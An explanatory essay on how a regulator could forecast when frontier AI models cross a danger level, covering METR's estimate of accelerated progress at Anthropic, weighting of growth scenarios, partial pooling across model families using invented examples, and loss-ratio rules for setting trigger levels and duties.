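In November, METR reported on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its analysis in reasonable ways, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

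The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 depends on one particular analysis, just as the interval for models V to Z depends on assuming a straight line. METR allows for a wider range in its overall judgment. It thinks Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot narrow that range themselves because of Anthropic's redactions.

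The same few readings can also fit a single jump rather than a lasting speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos Preview and the old rate of progress before and after it. Readings from unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. The difference matters for a forecast because a jump raises the frontier but leaves the doubling time unchanged, while a lasting speed-up keeps widening the gap between old and new forecasts.

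If growth after model Z is 1.9 times as fast as the fitted line, the frontier reaches a 64-hour time horizon in 4.3 months, sooner than the 5.1 months at the upper edge of the original interval. Across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, the wait falls from 7.4 months to 2.8. These figures assume that the index and time horizons speed up by the same factor, which nobody has established.

Growth could also keep accelerating. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that better models could speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. She also explains that two things work against this: researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labor, and each improvement is harder to find once they have made the easy ones. A forecaster should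 therefore include an accelerating curve without assuming it is correct.

### Several shapes, with weights fixed in advance

Forecasters who study the same data still disagree about the shape of the trend. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that disagreement over how far the time-horizon trend would accelerate could lead to "vastly different predictions". A regulator can use several shapes without settling that dispute, weighting each by the probability that it is right.

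The table does this for the invented models. In the slowdown, growth after model Z falls to half its past rate, and in the speed-up it doubles. All three shapes have the same scatter around them.

| Shape | Weight set in advance | Chance that a model released 6 months after Z exceeds 64 hours | Weight after a model released 4 months after Z reads 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 25 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
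| Steady growth | 50 percent | 10 percent | 44 percent |
| Speed-up | 25 percent | 97 percent | 52 percent |
| **Weighted total** | | **30 percent** | |

A straight-line forecast gives a one in ten chance of passing the danger level within six months. Allowing for a speed-up or a slowdown, with equal weight on each, triples that chance. This is because a speed-up makes passing the level almost certain, while a slowdown can only remove a risk that was already small.

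The weights are judgments, so the regulator should show how changing them affects the total. If the speed-up has a weight of 10 percent, with steady growth adjusted to compensate, the total falls to 17 percent. If the speed-up has 40 percent, the total rises to 43 percent. A regulator who would start work on safeguards at any of these totals doesn't need to settle the exact weights.

The regulator should publish the weight it gives each shape before the next model appears. Otherwise it will be tempted to favor whichever shape fits the latest reading or supports its existing trigger level. When the new reading arrives, the regulator multiplies each weight by the probability of that reading under that shape, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100 percent. In the example, one reading of 48 hours doubles the weight on the speed-up but leaves 44 percent on steady growth. That is a large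 change from one model, and the regulator should make it smaller if the reading is uncertain.

### Testing the forecast on later models

A close fit to past models is poor evidence that a forecast will be right, as the S-curve showed. A better test is to fit the curve to only the earlier models and check whether it predicts the latest ones.

If we hide model Z and fit a line to the other four, the line predicts 15.5 hours for Z, against an actual 16. The prediction's 90 percent interval is 7 to 36 hours, so many wrong curves would have passed the same test. METR's original trend gives a more useful test. Seven-month doublings from Sonnet 3.7's one hour in February 2025 predict 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of that measurement's interval is above 3.3.

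In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) checked their own August forecast. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They estimate from METR's Anthropic report that the speedup did reach that level. They examined several explanations for the miss but could not settle on one.

Their response to it is a useful model for a regulator. They kept their simulation but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's new estimate, then compared the result with simpler extrapolations. They were forecasting the date when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The filtered simulation gave a median of February 2027, and the simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filter's one weakness is that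 METR's estimate is itself very uncertain. A regulator using this approach should keep futures from across METR's whole range, in proportion to how well each one matches.

When outcomes have fallen outside its past intervals, the regulator should widen the next one. For each old forecast, it divides the error by the distance from the best estimate to the edge of the interval, with both measured in doublings. A result of 1.5 means that the outcome was 1.5 times as far from the estimate as the edge was. If that is the worst result on record, the regulator multiplies the width of its new interval, in doublings, by 1.5. The 12-month forecast for the invented models then widens from 63–243 hours to 45–340 hours.

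The confidence we can place in the wider interval depends on the number of past forecasts. If the new error comes from the same source as *n* old ones, each of the *n* + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the new error is no larger than the largest old one is therefore *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). Nine past forecasts are enough for a 90 percent interval, and four are enough for only an 80 percent interval.

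Few regulators will have nine scored forecasts of the frontier. They can start by forecasting later models from older data alone, and by including other capability tests. Forecasts that cover the same months tend to fail together, so nine forecasts of one year provide much less evidence than nine spread over several. Regulators also can't learn from past errors about a change in growth that has never happened before, so they still need to include the speed-up among the growth curves they consider. In the invented example, widening the interval makes its upper edge reach 64 hours at 3.8 months after model Z instead of 5.1. If growth doubles, the best estimate reaches 64 hours at 4.1 months.

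## Pooling evidence across model families

The line through models V to Z doesn't account for who built them. Real frontier models come from several developers with different methods, and some developers may improve their models faster than others. A regulator could fit a separate trend to each family, but most families have only a few models, so each trend would be very uncertain.

Suppose five model families have measured growth rates of 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.40 doublings a month. The average is 0.25, almost the same as the slope of the line through V to Z. Each rate has a standard error of 0.10, which is about what three models released at intervals of a little over two months would give, assuming the random error of 0.32 doublings from the earlier error budget.

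Fitting a separate trend to each model family shows the fastest family doubling its time horizon every 2.5 months, while fitting one trend to all families gives a doubling time of 4 months for each. The first approach treats every fluke in a family's few readings as part of its trend, and the second rules out any difference between developers. Partial pooling, which *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes as the intermediate option, estimates each family's trend as a weighted mix of its own data and the average of all families.

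### How much weight a family's own data should get

Partial pooling starts from two equations, one for the measurements and one for the families:

*y* = *θ* + measurement error, with standard deviation *s*

*θ* = *μ* + family difference, with standard deviation *t*

*θ* is a family's true growth rate, *y* is its measured rate, and *μ* is the average true rate across all families. The standard error *s* measures how far *y* is likely to be from *θ*. In this section, *t* is the spread of true rates across families, not a date.

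The estimate gives a weight *w* to the family's own measurement and 1 − *w* to the average. Its error is

*w*(*y* − *θ*) + (1 − *w*)(*μ* − *θ*).

The two parts are independent, so the expected squared error is *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*t*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *ws*² = (1 − *w*)*t*², and therefore

*w* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²).

A family's own data get more weight when families truly differ and less when its measurement is noisy.

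For the fastest family, *y* is 0.40, *s* is 0.10 and *μ* is 0.25. If *t* is 0.05, the weight is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0125 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.28. If *t* is 0.10, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.325. The last column of the table assumes the family's newest model has a time horizon of 16 hours, like model Z, so it is two doublings below the danger level of 64 hours.

| True spread *t* | Weight on the family's own data | Estimated doublings a month | Doubling time in months | Months until 64 hours |
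|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one trend for all) | 0 percent | 0.25 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 percent | 0.28 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.10 | 50 percent | 0.325 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.20 | 80 percent | 0.37 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited (separate trends) | 100 percent | 0.40 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The pooled estimate is also more precise than the family's own estimate. Its standard deviation is *st* ÷ √(*s*² + *t*²), which is 0.071 when *t* is 0.10, compared with 0.10 for the measurement alone. This formula assumes that the all-family average is known exactly. With five families the average is uncertain, so the actual gain in precision is smaller.

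### Five families barely determine the spread

Everything in that table depends on *t*, which the regulator must estimate from the same few families. Measurement error adds to the true differences, so the variance of the measured growth rates should be about *t*² + *s*². In the example, that variance is 0.0092, slightly less than the 0.01 that measurement error alone would produce. The best estimate of *t* is therefore zero, and a regulator who used it would give all five families the same trend.

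But the 95 percent interval for *t* runs from 0 to 0.26. At the top of that range, the fastest family's own data would get 87 percent of the weight. The five readings are therefore consistent with anything from ignoring a family's own record to relying on it almost entirely. More families would help, but slowly. If the rates follow a bell curve, the standard error of their estimated variance with *J* families is √(2 ÷ (*J* − 1)) times the true variance, which is 71 percent for five families and 14 percent for 100.

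When the data can't settle *t*, the answer depends heavily on the prior, meaning the probability the regulator gives to each value of *t* before seeing any data. Three common priors give different results for the fastest family:

| Prior on the spread *t* | What it assumes | Estimated doublings a month | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | Families are probably much alike | 0.271 | 3.7 |
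| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.10 | Probably a modest spread, but a large one is possible | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | Every spread in the range is equally likely | 0.307 | 3.3 |

Much of the published advice on these priors is meant for people with more groups than a regulator has. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) chooses the half-normal because its 100 or more sites determine the spread well, and notes that the half-Cauchy is a common alternative when the data carry little information. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) recommends the half-Cauchy as a default. In *Minimaxity under the half-Cauchy prior*, Maruyama and Matsuda (2024) proved that no method has a smaller worst-case expected squared error than one using the half-Cauchy, but their proof only covers seven or more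 groups. For a uniform prior, *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's advice to have at least five groups. With fewer than three, the calculation doesn't produce a valid probability distribution.

A half-Cauchy prior is a reasonable choice for four or five families, although the proof doesn't cover that case. The regulator should choose the prior's scale before seeing the latest readings, and should also publish the forecast for several fixed values of *t*. If the decision is the same at *t* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.20, the regulator doesn't need to settle which prior is best.

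### What pooling has achieved

Hydrologists routinely pool short records. An engineer may need to estimate a once-in-a-century flood for a river with only 20 years of readings. A standard method divides each river's yearly peak flows by that river's typical peak, then combines the ratios from similar rivers to estimate how far a rare flood exceeds a typical one. The typical peak still comes from the river's own record where there is one. Hydrologists also check that the rivers are similar enough to combine.

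Economic forecasts give a more direct comparison of the three choices. *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2026) tests several methods of forecasting house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas. Separate forecasts were the least accurate for more than half of the areas. Full pooling reduced the average squared error by 8 percent. A form of partial pooling that estimates the spread from the data was more accurate than separate forecasts in over 90 percent of areas and, in a second test, for 98 percent of 187 consumer price categories. A regulator with only five model families can't expect such consistent gains, because these tests had hundreds of series from which to estimate the spread.

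Research on AI models has pooled several quantities, though the main examples don't pool the growth over time of different developers' models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 open models from 21 families. A family in their work is a set of models of different sizes built with the same recipe, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They first reduced the models' scores on standard tests to three measures of capability, which accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. With a single measure *S* and training compute *C*, their method is

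*S* = *a* + *b* × log *C*, with a separate *a* and *b* for each family,

score on a harder task = an S-curve in *S*, the same for all families.

The method allows model families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but it assumes that equally capable models do equally well on the harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted most of these curves to the 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. Their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with good results. For a regulator, this is evidence that cheap tests can help predict performance on expensive ones. The method doesn't help predict when models will reach a given level of performance, because it includes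 no trend over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) applied the same approach to 35 models from 7 families and cautioned that its extrapolations assume the fitted relationship holds far beyond the models observed.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the two equations above. The researchers infer each family's underlying skill, the latent variable, from data because they can't observe it directly. They assume this skill follows a bell curve across families. Each model's ability is its family's skill plus an effect of its size and amount of training data. That effect is the same for every family, so the framework partially pools the families' starting levels and completely pools their slopes.

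Cai and colleagues fitted the framework to 285 open models. They counted fine-tuned versions as separate families, which gave them 170 families averaging fewer than two models each. They then withheld models such as the largest Llama 3 and predicted their scores. Nearly all of the 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual result. However, smaller versions of those models remained in the data, so the test shows how well the framework predicts a larger model from a family already in the data, which is easier than predicting a new developer's first model. They left family-specific slopes to future work, but a regulator needs those slopes to compare developers' growth.

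The Epoch Capabilities Index pools tests instead of families. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it, the index assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and models that took several of the tests link the others together. Two developers' models can therefore be compared even if they have no test in common. The current version also uses Bayesian methods to express the uncertainty in each result, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

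The index doesn't rely on assumptions about how fast model families improve, so a regulator could use it to measure each family before deciding how much evidence to pool. Its capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But a single score leaves out differences between developers. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test, and several did worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

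Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They needed the slope of capability against compute when methods stay fixed, and only three model families, all of them Llama, had enough data. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Using the average, they estimated that the compute needed falls sixfold a year. The individual slopes imply yearly falls of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

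The slopes differ enough to matter for a compute threshold. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the average slope implies that it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, but the lowest implies only 5 × 10^24. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the lowest slope but had no strong reason to exclude it, and they gave an overall range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction. Three families from one developer can't show how much slopes vary across the industry.

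### One shared slope, for success but not for growth

The best evidence for complete pooling comes from METR's success curves. METR's predictions on unseen tasks improved as it pulled the AI models' separate slopes closer to their average, so it settled on a single shared slope, which predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian replicated this result, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

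Robot learning provides a similar case. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) used success rates from small sets of human demonstrations to predict success rates with larger sets. Separate slopes fitted the original data better, but they partly fitted noise, and their prediction error was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for a shared slope.

Neither result supports using one growth rate for all developers. METR's shared slope describes how a single model's success depends on task length. Nguyen and Fithian used release dates only to plot their results after fitting. Two developers' models could have identical slopes on the success curve even if one developer's time horizons doubled every three months and the other's every six.

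### When families are not draws from one population

Partial pooling treats model families as draws from one population. This assumes that the regulator has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one family to grow faster than another. Cai and colleagues describe their model families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families.

The assumption fails when one developer finds a new method. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made that month from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low over the following year. Every model in their data that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Pooling OpenAI's first results with those of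 other developers' older models would have made the forecast worse, because the other families hadn't yet adopted the method.

Anthropic's recent progress raises the same problem. In the METR study described earlier, the estimated speed-up at Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If Anthropic has a method that the others lack, the lower figure describes the industry but understates Anthropic's pace. The data from a single family can also be ambiguous. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives a speed-up of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where the change in trend begins.

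Open and closed models may also belong to different populations. Developers of closed models often withhold compute figures and, as a commenter notes in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, focus less on small models. Estimates of how capability grows with compute within a family therefore come mostly from open models, while the leading models are closed. Developers' priorities also differ. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that for each point gained on a coding test, Google's models gained 1.15 points on a science test, while DeepSeek's gained 0.23. Some of that difference is probably noise, since the estimates use only 4 to 10 releases per developer.

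A regulator can give open and closed model families separate averages and link those averages at a higher level. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes how to add such levels. But five families might split into three closed and two open ones, which leaves almost no information about the spread within each group, so the extra level can't be expected to solve the problem without more data.

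Copying between model families causes a subtler error. Developers can train a model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of progress because such models owe part of their capability to compute spent elsewhere. Families that copy one another also grow at similar rates, so the estimated spread is small and partial pooling pulls every family strongly toward the average. This is reasonable while the copying continues, but if the leader makes a discovery and keeps it secret, pooling based on past similarity will hide the new gap. Families that copy one another are also not independent evidence, so the standard error understates the uncertainty in their average.

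### Forecasting the fastest family

Even when its assumptions hold, partial pooling minimizes the average error over all families, but the first family to reach the danger level determines when safeguards have to be ready. Suppose the fastest family in the example has a true growth rate of 0.40 doublings a month. A regulator who assumes a spread of 0.05 will expect it to reach 64 hours in 7.1 months, but it will take 5.0. Full pooling carries a greater risk of this kind of error. It was the least accurate method for 40 percent of the price categories that Pesaran and colleagues studied, and they warn that it can do badly for series far from the average.

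Taking the measured 0.40 at face value would usually overestimate that family's growth, because the highest of several noisy readings tends to be too high. If all five families truly grew at 0.25, measurement error would still push at least one reading to 0.40 or higher 29 percent of the time. Some pooling is therefore worthwhile even for the family with the highest reading.

Heavy-tailed distributions are a compromise. With a bell curve, pooling moves a family's estimate the same fraction of the way toward the average however far away it is. With a Cauchy distribution, extreme families are less surprising, so their estimates move less. A Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.05 raises the estimate for the fastest family from 0.28 to 0.31. For a family measured at 0.75, the bell curve gives 0.35 and the Cauchy distribution about 0.70. A regulator can combine this with the half-Cauchy prior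 on *t*, which is a separate choice about how large the spread is. Heavy tails also preserve extreme measurement errors, so testers should measure an outlying family again on different tasks.

The regulator should also leave out one whole family at a time and predict it from the others. METR's "leave-one-family-out" test withholds families of tasks, not of AI models, so it doesn't serve this purpose. In the example, leaving out the fastest family lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.21. With a spread of 0.05, the 90 percent prediction interval for the missing family runs from 0.01 to 0.42, which just includes its actual reading of 0.40. This pass is only weak reassurance, because the interval is so wide that almost any family would fall inside it. A failure would be much more informative, and the regulator should then stop pooling that family with the rest.

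Waiting to confirm an outlier uses up time the regulator may need. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth and found that their method could detect it within two to three months under moderate noise. Detection was slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as is likelier after one developer's discovery. The method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no speed-up. Two or three months is about half the time the fastest family would need to reach 64 hours, so the regulator can't safely ignore a possible speed-up until it is certain.

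A forecast should therefore cover the first family to reach the danger level as well as the average family. The calculation draws a growth rate for each family from its partially pooled estimate and remaining uncertainty, records which family reaches 64 hours first, and repeats this many times. The table assumes all five families have a model at 16 hours today, but in practice each should start from its own latest reading.

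| True spread *t* | Average family | Family measured at 0.40 | First of the five, median | First of the five, one-in-ten fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.0 months | 7.1 months | 6.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.10 | 8.0 months | 6.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 0.20 | 8.0 months | 5.4 months | 5.1 months | 4.1 months |

The median forecast for when the first family reaches the threshold is earlier than the forecast for the family that now looks fastest, because any of the other four could turn out to be faster. At a spread of 0.10, a regulator who planned around the average family would expect to have 8 months, but there is an even chance that some developer reaches the threshold in less than 6.

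## Setting the trigger level

A regulator can't decide when to act from a forecast alone, even a good one. If there is an even chance that some developer reaches the danger level within six months, one regulator might start work on safeguards today and another might wait. Both could be reasonable if they disagree about how bad acting too early or too late would be.

### The loss-ratio rule

Let *C* be the loss from acting needlessly and *L* the loss from acting too late. Let *p* be the probability that the frontier will have reached the danger level by the time safeguards could be in force. A regulator that acts now has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, and one that waits has an expected loss of *pL*. Acting is better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

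*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *C*, the regulator should act once *p* passes 10 percent. If *L* and *C* are equal, it should wait until *p* reaches 50 percent. A regulator that plans around the best estimate therefore treats both mistakes as equally bad.

Doctors have had the same rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *B* ÷ *H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above. Because *B* is a net figure, *L* should be one too, and should leave out the price of the safeguards, which developers would have to pay anyway if the danger is real.

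Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, where the same outcome enters both the probability and the losses. Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 units, and a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of leading to one. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous model, *L* is 30. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* is 100. A regulator that combines the probability of an attack with a loss of 30 has counted the 30 percent twice and will act too late.

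In practice, "needlessly" usually means "early", because capability keeps growing. The rule still works if the losses build up month by month. Suppose each month that safeguards are in place too early causes a loss of *c*, and each month that they are late causes a loss of *l*. Delaying them by a month avoids a loss of *c* if the danger has not arrived and adds a loss of *l* if it has. The best date to introduce them is therefore when the probability that the danger has arrived reaches *c* ÷ (*c* + *l*).

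### From 64 hours to 20

For the invented models V to Z, suppose the danger level is 64 hours, or 6 doublings above one hour, and safeguards take four months to prepare. The fitted line grows by 0.2475 doublings a month. On the best estimate alone, the trigger level is

6 − 4 × 0.2475 = 5.01 doublings, or about 32 hours.

Three things could make that too high. The reading may be wrong, and here the reading error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The next model may stand above the trend line, where the scatter is 0.215. The line itself may be too shallow. Its slope has a standard error of 0.215 ÷ √160 = 0.017 doublings a month, or 0.07 over four months. If the three are independent, they combine to

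√(0.5² + 0.215² + 0.07²) = 0.55 doublings.

On a bell curve, 10 percent of outcomes are more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The regulator therefore subtracts another 1.28 × 0.55 = 0.70 doublings, which lowers the trigger level to 4.31 doublings, or about 20 hours. (Using Student's *t* distribution, to account for estimating two quantities from five points, would lower it to about 19 hours.) On the fitted line, the frontier reaches the 20-hour trigger 1.3 months after model Z and the 32-hour trigger 4.2 months after it. Allowing for uncertainty brings the start of work forward by 2.8 months. These figures assume that the regulator always has a fresh reading, since any wait for the next one adds to the lead time.

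When officials add a safety margin to each input separately, they raise the loss ratio implied by the trigger without anyone having decided to. Suppose a regulator takes the one-in-ten bad case for the reading, the scatter and the growth rate, and adds the three margins together. The total is 1.28 × (0.5 + 0.215 + 0.07) = 1.0 doubling, which gives a trigger of 16 hours. But all three are unlikely to go wrong together, so the chance of being late is only 3.4 percent. That trigger treats lateness as 29 times as bad as needless action, when the regulator meant nine. With one-in-twenty margins, the trigger falls to 13 hours and the chance of being late to less than 1 percent.

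The table shows how the trigger level, in hours, depends on the two inputs that matter most here.

| Standard deviation of the reading error, in doublings | *L* = *C* (act at 50 percent) | *L* = 4*C* (20 percent) | *L* = 9*C* (10 percent) | *L* = 99*C* (1 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 26 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.86 | 32 | 19 | 15 | 8 |
| 1.34 | 32 | 15 | 10 | 4 |

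The last two rows use the totals from the earlier error budget, first for the test alone and then with the gap between the test and real-world risk included. With either total, model Z's 16 hours is already past the trigger level at a loss ratio of nine. The first column is the same in every row because a regulator that considers both mistakes equally bad has no reason to move the trigger up or down, however poor its data.

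### Who sets the loss ratio

No measurement can supply the ratio of *L* to *C*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls defining intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge". Most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks haven't chosen the risk. The companies and governments that control it don't suffer most of the harm, and public opinion can be slow to force a change. These are good reasons for an elected legislature to set the ratio and for the agency to estimate the probabilities.

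The legislature should also set the ratio before officials see a reading. If officials choose it afterward, they can pick one that gives the answer they already wanted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar sequence common to risk-management standards, in which an organization fixes its criteria for acceptable risk while planning and later judges the risk against them.

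Few legislators will want to write down that acting too late is nine times as bad as acting needlessly. It may be easier for an agency to show them several trigger levels with the ratio each one implies. In the example, a trigger of 32 hours implies a ratio of 1, 20 hours a ratio of 9, and 13 hours a ratio of 99. Some legislators will find the implied ratio absurd, and should then either change the trigger or reconsider what ratio is reasonable. Doctors reacted similarly to the original rule. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have not widely used it because its thresholds looked implausibly far from those they applied in practice.

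Moderate disagreement about the ratio has a fairly small effect on the trigger unless the data are poor. Changing the ratio from 9 to 4 raises the trigger from 20 hours to 23, which delays the start by about a month. With the poorer data in the bottom row of the table, the same change raises the trigger from 10 hours to 15, a delay of more than two months.

### When the danger level is uncertain

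The calculation so far has assumed that the danger level is exactly 64 hours, but no regulator could know it that precisely. If there is a 95 percent probability that the true level is within a factor of two of 64 hours, its standard deviation is 0.51 doublings. Combining this with the other errors raises the total standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.75 doublings and lowers the trigger from 20 hours to about 17.

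Disagreement between experts can have a larger effect. Suppose half of them put the danger level at 32 hours and half at 128. The midpoint in doublings is still 64 hours, but a trigger of 20 hours would be late more than half the time if the first group is right. If the regulator gives each group equal weight, it has to lower the trigger to about 12 hours to keep the average chance of being late at 10 percent. At that level the chance is 20 percent if the danger level is 32 hours and almost nothing if it is 128.

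Better evidence about how capability leads to harm would narrow this range. Jackson and colleagues found that developers' own cyber thresholds don't provide it. Most treat danger as either present or absent, use undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and lack a baseline to compare the model with. A few are more exact, such as the AI company Magic's, which specifies a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure.

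Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a 32-hour time horizon has a 30 percent chance of being able to carry out a network intrusion from start to finish. If it can, the chance of serious harm within a year is 40 percent when defenders fix flaws quickly and 80 percent when they are slow, and both are equally likely. If it can't, the chance is 5 percent. The probability of serious harm is then

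0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5 percent.

The figure rises from 21.5 percent to 60 percent if a test shows that the model can carry out the intrusion, and falls to 15.5 percent if the defenders turn out to be quick. The danger level therefore depends on the state of defenses as well as on the model, and a regulator can use the size of these changes to see which to study first.

Jackson and colleagues worked through the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which automated, personalized messages got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same rate as messages from human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Results like that can fill in one node of the network. Many other nodes would rest on expert opinion, which modelers can treat as a data set whose size they choose. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge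 that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products. There is also no record of intolerable outcomes to check the network against. We should therefore trust such a network more for showing which assumptions matter than for its final percentage.

The law still needs a number that inspectors can apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, recommends thresholds specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would agree about a given model. The regulator should use the network to help choose the trigger level, but inspectors should not have to rerun it for each model, because two of them could easily disagree.

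### Cheap duties first

A single trigger starts every duty at once, although the duties differ greatly in cost. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that thresholds suit the purpose of each policy, and list disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate cases. The loss-ratio rule sets a threshold for each duty, since a duty with a small cost *C* becomes worthwhile at a low probability.

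Duties also differ in lead time. Building safeguards takes months, but a developer can postpone a release at once. For a postponement, the regulator only has to judge whether the model is dangerous now, so it can ignore growth and scatter and allow only for the reading error.

| Duty (invented loss ratios) | Lead time | *L* ÷ *C* | Act when *p* exceeds | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report test results and admit outside testers | 4 months | 99 | 1 percent | 13 hours |
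| Build the safeguards | 4 months | 9 | 10 percent | 20 hours |
| Postpone release until the safeguards work | None | 3 | 25 percent | 51 hours |

Between the second and third triggers, developers can sell their models while they prepare, and the regulator can look for confirmation. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the same situation in medicine. When the probability of disease falls between them, a doctor should order a test before deciding whether to treat the patient.

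A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. A model measured at 45 hours has about a 15 percent chance of a true time horizon above 64 hours. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives illustrative figures for two kinds of test. In the first, skilled testers draw out the harmful behavior 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is not. If they succeed, the 15 percent chance rises to 61 percent, and the regulator should postpone the release. If they fail, it falls to 2 percent.

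The second is a fixed list of 520 prompts. A dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one to one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 15 percent to 12, because even a dangerous model would usually pass. Kaur also points out that a 90 percent success rate for testers provides no evidence if they succeed equally often against safe and dangerous models. A law that lets developers avoid a costly duty by passing a test should therefore state how often a dangerous model would fail it.

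### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The 20-hour figure assumes growth stays on the fitted line. With the earlier weights of 25 percent on a slowdown, 50 percent on steady growth and 25 percent on a speed-up, the same 10 percent rule puts the trigger at 14 hours. But a regulator may not trust those weights enough to base a law on them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which lead to quite different trigger levels here.

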